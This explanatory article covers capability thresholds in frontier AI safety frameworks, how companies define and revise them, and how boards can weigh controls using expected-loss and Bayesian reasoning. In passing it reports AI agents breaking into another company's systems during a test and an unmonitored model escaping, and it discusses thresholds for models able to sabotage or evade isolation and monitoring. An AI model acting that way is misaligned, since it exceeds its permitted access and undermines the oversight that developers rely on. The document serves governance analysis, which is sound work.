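# Frontier AI capability thresholds as triggers for board-level security decisions

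## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability in an AI model, written down in advance, at which the developer says it will add safeguards or hold the model back. The capability might be helping someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. The companies that set these thresholds build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and publish the thresholds in safety frameworks. These policies tie each threshold to tests, safeguards and the people who decide. The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

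The practice dates from 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed it. Anthropic released the first version of its policy that September. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, Anthropic set out capability levels and the protections each would require, and promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its framework in December. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They voluntarily committed to publish thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies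 joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

### Compute, risk, outcome and capability

The simplest measure for a threshold is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and its provider then has extra duties (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Compute is easy to measure and a developer can forecast it early, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes that better algorithms can produce worrying abilities from less compute, and that a very large model may have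 only harmless ones. Both works support using compute only as a first filter.

Risk thresholds directly state how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. In principle this is what everyone wants to know, but the estimates are still very unreliable because frontier AI has nothing comparable to aviation regulators' long records of well-understood failures.

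Developers set outcome thresholds by identifying a catastrophe and working back to what could cause it. Meta's framework lists outcomes the company wants to avoid enabling, each with threat scenarios that could bring it about. One outcome is the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, small cells of such people consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta's testers then assess whether the company's model would uniquely enable the scenario.

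A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. METR found thresholds of this kind in nine of the twelve policies. They are popular because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and testers can measure them more readily than they can estimate risk.

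A capability threshold only approximates risk, because the harm that follows from a capability also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able they are, whether they can access the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. They propose choosing a tolerable level of risk first, mapping the routes from capability to harm, finding the capability at which risk would exceed the chosen level, and then basing decisions mainly on that capability.

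Developers had made little progress on setting risk tolerances by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16 per cent on this criterion. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. So a director who hears that a model has reached a threshold learns that it can do something dangerous, but still has to ask how probable the harm is and how much of it the company has agreed to accept.

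A newer proposal would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on perplexity limits they would not pass until methods for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. According to his figures, reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main internal dataset, "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and OpenAI expects more to emerge at about 0.68 to 0.7. Perplexity has some of compute's appeal because it is a single number, but it also has a similar defect. Pachocki concedes that it does not map directly onto tasks and that developers use different test data. The outlet knew of no other developer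 that had agreed to the proposal.

### From a capability to a control

A capability threshold works as a conditional promise that the developer will take a specified action if a model has a specified capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this an "if-then" structure, which has four steps.

1. **The developer names a capability.** Staff and outside experts draw up a threat model, a plausible path from the model to a catastrophe, and pick out the abilities that the path depends on. METR lists the most common subjects as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

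2. **Testers look for it.** An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as a set of questions or a simulated network to attack. Some evaluations measure uplift: how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. Testers also have to work at elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance the model is capable of. A model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with better instructions and tools, so a low score after weak elicitation says little about safety. Seven of the twelve policies commit the developer to elicitation of this sort.

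3. **Someone with authority decides that the model has reached the level.** Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which a third version replaced in February 2026, kept this apart from the testing. A preliminary and then a comprehensive assessment came first, and a "capability decision" came after them.

4. **Controls follow.** Controls are security measures and safeguards, among them isolated computers, monitoring, limits on access and protection of the model weights. The weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever copies them can run it. Eleven of the twelve policies cover their security.

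The capability level determines when the controls must be ready. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at its High level. At Critical, the higher of its two levels, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Some policies go further and include conditions for halting work. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and for halting development in eight.

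This process is useful because the developer commits to the fourth step before seeing the results of the second. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this keeps companies from building expensive protections too early or rushing to build them too late. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a risk threshold set in advance makes this harder. The same seems to be true of capability thresholds.

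### When the controls are enough

A model that reaches a capability threshold may still go on sale. The developer must next decide whether the residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place, is low enough for further training or release. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate "acceptable training or deployment" threshold.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the same post, it said it believed Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. "Critical" described what the model could do with the right tools and access, so OpenAI could judge that Astra met the threshold and still consider it safe enough to release with safeguards.

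The judgement about controls is less firm than the one about capability. It combines test results with the expected strength of the safeguards and the resilience of society, and it needs a baseline against which to measure added risk. A company can fix the baseline at a past date. For example, METR quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. The company can also compare its model with whatever else is available today. This baseline responds better to events but can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", where each new model adds only a little to the existing danger, but the additions compound over several models.

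Competition can also lead a company to loosen the safeguards it promised to apply once a model reaches a threshold. According to the Forum's mid-2025 description of their policies, OpenAI and Anthropic could both reconsider required safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI could do so only if it rigorously confirmed that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledged the change and remained more protective than the rival.

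### Three events that people call a crossing

Reports that a model has "crossed a threshold" can refer to a high test score, a precautionary designation or a confirmed designation. Astra received all three in 2026.

The score was 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI did not rest its decision on that number. It worried about contamination, the possibility that a model has met test material in training, and built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. There is a further gap between score and threshold. ExploitBench tests known flaws, whereas the Critical threshold concerns zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. A perfect score is compatible with falling short of that. (In the second test Astra did find and use two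 zero-days, which is closer to the point.)

A precautionary designation means treating a model as past a threshold because the evidence cannot rule it out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one that OpenAI made for its model Astra on 7 August, after concluding from early evaluations and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical capability. While testing continued, OpenAI began to tighten isolation, network access and the protection of Astra's weights, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

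OpenAI confirmed the designation 25 days later, writing that it believed Astra met the threshold after experts had watched the model build working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating in November and restricted access to vetted customers.

Strictly speaking, a crossing is a developer's formal decision that a model has reached a capability threshold, so only the confirmed designation counts. But for the people who had to secure Astra, the important date was 7 August, because major restrictions began when there was doubt about whether the model had reached the threshold, before the designation was confirmed.

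### Who decides, and why the board is involved

The decision usually passes from the testers to an internal safety group, then to the chief executive, and finally to the board for oversight. At OpenAI, a technical team runs evaluations and reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal leaders. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says this group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above management, may oversee these decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Other companies have different arrangements. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Officer.

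Directors of most companies leave the details of computer security to specialists, but at a frontier AI company the specialists' requirements can stop the main work. In summer 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test and as evidence about Astra mounted, OpenAI halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and puts the overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored. Revenue was also delayed, because OpenAI postponed parts of Astra's development and release, and later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, while it worked to meet its own safety standards.

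California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to defining measurable risk tiers by capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer that ignores its own threshold therefore risks breaking the law in California, so directors have good reason to ask for evidence that the promised controls exist.

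*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that company frameworks and compute rules specify what developers must do as capability rises, but contain little about who downstream may obtain the capability. A bank or hospital that learns a model has crossed a threshold must therefore work out for itself who might soon use such a model against it.

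## What the companies' own documents count as a crossing

Each company writes its own thresholds, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025. Anthropic uses version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The table compares their wording.

| Area and level | Capability named | Phrase that triggers action | Control that follows |
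|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, OpenAI High | Automating whole attacks, or the finding and use of flaws that matter in practice | "removes existing bottlenecks" | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Cyber, OpenAI Critical | Finding and exploiting zero-days, or running new kinds of attack | "without human intervention", or "given only a high level desired goal" | Halt development until a Critical standard for controls exists |
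| Cyber, Anthropic | No separate threshold | None | None |
| Biology, OpenAI High | Helping a novice create a known threat | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Biology, OpenAI Critical | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the laboratory work itself | "enable an expert", or "without human intervention" | Halt, as for cyber |
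| Biology, Anthropic CB-1 | Helping people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons and use them | "significantly help" | Keep or improve current filters, access controls, testing and security |
| Biology, Anthropic CB-2 | Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons | "functionally substitute" | At least the same protections over more uses; advice to policymakers |
| AI research, OpenAI High | Giving every researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer | "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Strong security |
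| AI research, OpenAI Critical | Fully automated AI research | "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a fivefold speed-up | Halt, as for cyber |
| AI research, Anthropic | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | "fully substitute", or "dramatic acceleration" | Log all critical development work; ambitious security research; risk reports with outside review |

The clearest difference is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI can declare a model Critical but Anthropic's policy has no equivalent declaration. Anthropic does have a threshold for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It covers AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough skill at subterfuge to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. OpenAI places comparable abilities, such as undermining safeguards, in its "research categories",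 which it studies without assigning them a High or Critical level.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds for biology look similar but differ in detail. OpenAI's covers a model that enables someone with a basic relevant background to create a known threat. Anthropic's requires that the model significantly help such people both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it, and that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. On a literal reading, a model that enabled such a person to make a small quantity of a known toxin would meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Anthropic's.

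The higher biology thresholds differ more. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team design, test and disperse a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists, whom the team would have needed with, for example, only the best models of 2023. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level by doing all the engineering or synthesis itself through connected laboratory equipment, a route with no counterpart at Anthropic.

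Both companies set numerical thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement, such as from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic requires only a doubling of the pace, which it defines as two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, together making training 3 × 3 = 9 times more effective. At double the pace, training would become 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective in one year, not the 18 times that doubling the yearly figure would give.

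Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to bring further acceleration. It counts a doubling that it observes "or expect[s]", and it later declared the threshold met based on a forecast.

### High and Critical

OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. For models rated High in cyber, safeguards against misalignment must also be ready before employees use the model on a large scale, because a model that could get past isolation or monitoring might leave OpenAI unable to track the other risks.

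In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its framework listed detailed controls only for High. For Critical, in all three areas, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified an adequate standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI committed to starting work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal decision. That wording gave it a basis for tightening controls on Astra in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

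### The Critical cyber threshold, clause by clause

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to use tools to find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without ...". The second is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

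A test can settle some of this quite well. An attack either works or fails on a given piece of software, and testers can ask the software's maintainers whether they already knew of a flaw. Testers can also check "without human intervention" by logging every human action during a run, but somebody first has to decide whether choosing the target beforehand, or restarting a run that got stuck, counts as intervention.

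No number defines "many," so testers can count the systems a model breaks into and still not know whether the total qualifies. It also isn't clear what they should count. One flaw in a widely used browser might expose hundreds of millions of machines, while ten flaws in ten obscure programs might expose very few. The experts who assessed Astra watched it attack a browser and an operating system, and someone had to judge whether success on targets like these showed that it could attack many others.

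A "hardened" system is one whose owners have added defences and removed easy ways in. Hardening comes in degrees, and OpenAI's High threshold concerns "reasonably hardened" targets, so the difference between High and Critical depends partly on what "reasonably" means. "Critical systems" is also imprecise. A power station's control system plainly qualifies, and a browser arguably does because so much else depends on it. "Real-world" is clearer, since it excludes targets built only for the test, though testers can run a copy of real software on their own machines.

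Security teams grade flaws by the damage they could do. By "all severity levels," OpenAI probably means that a model must be able to find the most severe flaws, not only minor ones. That reading makes the clause useful, but readers have to infer it. Read literally, the phrase would exclude a model that found only the most severe flaws, which would be absurd.

The two conditions are joined by "or", so evidence for either is enough to declare a crossing, but OpenAI can rule one out only by showing that the model meets neither. The second condition omits the words "many" and "critical systems", and it doesn't require a zero-day, since a new strategy could combine known flaws. It depends on the word "novel", which is probably the hardest in the threshold to test. One example OpenAI gives of what it fears is new methods of command-and-control, which attackers use to direct machines they have taken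 over. An expert who hasn't seen a method before can't easily tell whether anyone else has.

OpenAI paraphrased the threshold when it announced that Astra had met it. According to OpenAI, Astra could discover zero-days and work out attacks on "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This version keeps "many" but omits "all severity levels" and "critical". "Without a person guiding each step" is also looser than "without human intervention", since a person might still help with some steps. A paraphrase for the public doesn't amend the framework, but it does suggest that OpenAI read the clauses for their general sense and did not treat each word as a separate test.

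Under its framework, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has reached the level, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation by experts or outside testers. The group decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may later reveal more. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model hasn't reached a level than a high score is that it has.

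### Alert levels at Google DeepMind and scenarios at Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, these included the ability to help people enough with high-impact cyberattacks, or with biological and similar weapons, to add expected harm on a severe scale. They also included the ability to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. These phrases need at least as much interpretation as OpenAI's, since someone has to decide what the added harm amounts to and who estimates it.

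Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. Testers run early-warning evaluations at intervals, and a model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round. Reaching the alert threshold triggers a response plan, which can include pausing deployment or development. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it was still below the critical level. The alert therefore did not count as a crossing, though it did require the company to start preparing for one.

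Meta's 2025 framework tied its decisions to the threat scenarios described earlier. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the company would stop development. If the model gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario, Meta would keep it in-house. The word "uniquely" made the first rule depend on what else was available, so a rival's release could mean that Meta no longer had to stop developing a model. The framework covered cyber, chemical and biological risks but had no threshold for AI research.

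### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. The commitment didn't depend on anyone else's behaviour. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. At the AI research threshold, it recommends that developers be able to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use stolen model weights to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that threshold is to pursue ambitious security research projects, log its development work and publish its findings. It hopes to bring the industry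 up to the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models past its AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic can also pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

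Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. Risk reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger left after safeguards and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. A safety roadmap lists public goals, and the company grades itself on them. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to at least match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026 in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. An outsider can track a goal like this more easily than a general promise of adequate safety, though missing it would not stop a model's release.

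Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would determine how fast the field moved, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that setting a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue.

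Critics object that Anthropic gave up the commitments that mattered when it ended its unilateral pledges to slow or stop. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy positions, listed this change among the reasons to doubt what Anthropic stood for. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei replied by listing costly decisions as counterevidence, including support for California's SB 53 and a delay to the company's model Mythos.

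Amodei's list is evidence of the company's intentions, but it doesn't restore the commitment. The old promise applied when a careless rival was close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to hurry, and version 3 exempts that case. Whether the two remaining promises apply depends on competitors' unreleased models and private precautions, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

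Still, an unconditional promise means little if the company would rewrite it under pressure, and a company can pause without having promised to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision the company said it made independently of any safety incident. Nobody outside the company could have used the policy to require that delay.

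### Can a company decide its own result?

A company that chooses the wording of a threshold, interprets it and can change it has a good deal of control over whether its model crosses that threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic are both open about their power to make changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes the framework as "a living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy.

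The criticism covers vague controls as well as vague capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post responding to that version, praises its clearer structure and its attention to misalignment during internal use. But the post reports finding almost nothing on how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right, since OpenAI states no probability for "sufficiently". The 2025 comparative assessment found a related gap in OpenAI's risk tolerance.

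A company can also remove a whole category. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical level for persuasion, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, and after that no persuasion result could count as a crossing. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society, and it kept separate rules against political manipulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi disagreed, arguing that the need for a wider response did not relieve OpenAI of its own part.

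It is harder to judge whether a model has crossed Anthropic's AI research threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, which concerned automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3 of its policy took effect with a single, more demanding threshold.

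Version 3 removed a threshold that Anthropic's models might soon have crossed, which will look suspicious to some readers, but the scrutiny attached to that threshold remained. Anthropic had already committed to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Version 3 also made risk reports regular and kept a threshold for misaligned systems.

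Anthropic then reworded the new threshold twice. In April it explained that "double the rate" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it decided not to count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making that progress much faster than it would otherwise be. The company wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. The July change narrows the threshold, which Anthropic admits has "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate sections on the two revised thresholds, so readers can see that they changed.

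The companies' best reply is that fixed numbers go out of date. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its standard of tests specified in advance with a requirement for a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It had found that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed often. It also dropped a rule that testing should leave a sixfold safety margin in the scale of training, because evaluation science could not support such confident predictions.

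But the same review shows that numbers make lapses easier to identify. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. The first and third lapses were plain because the policy contained a number, whereas a breach of a duty to test "regularly" could not have been reported so exactly. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one produced rushed work.

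Numerical thresholds also require judgement. Anthropic's AI research threshold includes a doubling, a cost factor of five and a baseline drawn from at least three generations of models, but the company struggled to apply it because it is hard to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers adopt shared, adjustable limits on capability, based on perplexity, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. InfoCom reports that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that OpenAI's published values come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. A limit based on such values would leave the company to assess its own compliance.

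The criticism is mostly right about the power companies hold, but precise scores would only partly solve the problem. Fixing the rules for changing thresholds would help more. Anthropic records every revision and publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. This is better than changing the text quietly, but it still allows a company to announce a looser threshold and apply it the same day. A director told that a model has not crossed a threshold should ask which version applied when the tests began, and whether the model would have crossed under the previous version.

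The law only partly limits this freedom. GovAI notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act build on company frameworks, but both companies keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance document was weaker than its main policy and had no binding provisions on internal use. A company's advertised thresholds may therefore be stricter than those a regulator can enforce.

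### The revision OpenAI promised

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The announcement came after OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical and after an unreleased model that it had not been monitoring escaped.

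The April 2025 framework appears to be the latest public version of OpenAI's thresholds as of early December 2026, although OpenAI's practice has changed since then. In November OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to release. It also described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra at that level under the old wording. This wasn't clearly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. However, the framework still lists controls only up to High, so anyone who wants to know what OpenAI requires at Critical has to piece it together from separate announcements.

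## How strong the evidence must be before controls change

Controls take money and time whether or not a model turns out to be dangerous, and a developer can seldom be certain that a model has reached a capability threshold. It therefore has to decide how likely that must be before it acts. That depends on the harm at stake, how much of it the control would prevent, and how much money and time the control would take. A probability high enough to justify tighter security for model weights may be too low to justify cancelling a product.

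### From a tolerable risk to a threshold

In principle, a company could estimate the risk from its model and compare it with a fixed limit. The British nuclear industry works this way. There, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues would use such limits mainly to set capability thresholds.

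Suppose a company is willing to add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the chance that a terrorist group acquires a biological weapon. It would estimate how much a model of a given ability would help with each step the group has to take, then set the capability threshold where the added risk passes that limit. After that, it doesn't need a new risk estimate for every model. A common limit also helps the company treat different dangers alike. Without one, it could accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing.

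Because there have been so few past incidents, assessors have to base risk estimates on modelling and expert opinion. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. Companies also have a motive to underestimate risk, since this lets them set more lenient thresholds. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate. Even then, they would use risk limits to inform the choice of threshold, but not to settle it.

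Directors can't simply adopt a risk threshold from another field. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly likelihood of between one in a million and one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 AI experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should be justified and account for uncertainty, and that reliable ways of estimating risk were lacking, but they reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold.

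### The expected-loss rule

A company can still reason clearly with rough numbers. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the loss to expect if it has and the company does nothing, r the share of that loss that a control would prevent, and C the control's cost. Without the control, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the company pays C for certain and still expects to lose the part that the control doesn't prevent, p × (1 − r) × L. The control is worth adding if

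C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C.

The break-even probability is therefore C ÷ (r × L). Suppose L is $2 billion, r is 0.6 and C is $80 million. After a crossing, the control would prevent $1.2 billion of loss, so the break-even probability is 80 ÷ 1,200, or 6.7 per cent. A company that is 90 per cent sure its model has not crossed the threshold should still add the control, because the remaining 10 per cent chance is above the break-even.

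L is smaller than the damage from a catastrophe, because a crossing may well not lead to one. An L of $2 billion could represent a 1 per cent chance of $200 billion in damage. Estimates of that chance are unreliable, and errors in them matter a great deal. If the chance were really 0.1 per cent, L would fall to $200 million and the break-even would rise to 67 per cent. The same would happen if a board counted only the company's own losses and these were a tenth of the total. Because the harm falls largely on the public, Koessler and colleagues would ideally have regulators set the limits.

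Some regulators make the rule more cautious. Under a principle that began in British workplace safety law, a company must keep reducing certain risks until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If that meant a cost three times the benefit (again an invented figure), the break-even in the example would drop to 2.2 per cent. The Dutch nuclear industry is also especially averse to large accidents. For an accident that would kill ten times as many people, the probability it will accept is a hundred times lower, whereas a calculation based only on expected deaths would make it ten times lower.

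### What a test result changes

Test results change the estimated probability that a model has crossed a capability threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers for using yes-or-no cut-offs, which class models as risky or safe with no probabilities attached. It proposes Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of many factors and update them all when new evidence arrives. Such a network can start from expert opinion, which real data would gradually outweigh. For example, an expert's estimate of 20 per cent might count for as much as two crossings in ten past cases.

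The simplest version has one unknown, whether the model has crossed the threshold, and one test, which a model passes by succeeding at its dangerous tasks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that experts put p at 20 per cent before the test, and that 90 per cent of models that have crossed pass, as do 15 per cent of those that have not. Of 1,000 such models, 200 have crossed, and 180 of those pass. Of the other 800, 120 pass. So 180 of the 300 passes come from models that have crossed, and a pass raises p to 60 per cent. Only 20 of the 700 failures come from models that have crossed, so a failure lowers p to 2.9 per cent, which is below the break-even.

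If the testers use careless prompts or leave out useful tools, and only half of the crossed models pass as a result, then 100 crossed models fail alongside the same 680 uncrossed ones. In that case p after a failure is 100 ÷ 780, or 12.8 per cent, which is still high enough to justify the cost of the control.

| What the company knows | Chance of a crossing | Expected loss the control prevents | Add the $80 million control? |
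|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% | $240 million | Yes |
| Model passed the strong test | 60% | $720 million | Yes |
| Model failed the strong test | 2.9% | $34 million | No |
| Model failed the weak test | 12.8% | $154 million | Yes |

A company that let the weak test decide would do worse than one that ran no test at all. If it simply adds the control, its expected total is $240 million: $80 million for the control and $160 million for the losses that the control doesn't prevent. If it adds the control only after a pass, the total is about $208 million with the strong test but $298 million with the weak one, because half of the crossed models then get no control. (This leaves out the cost of testing.)

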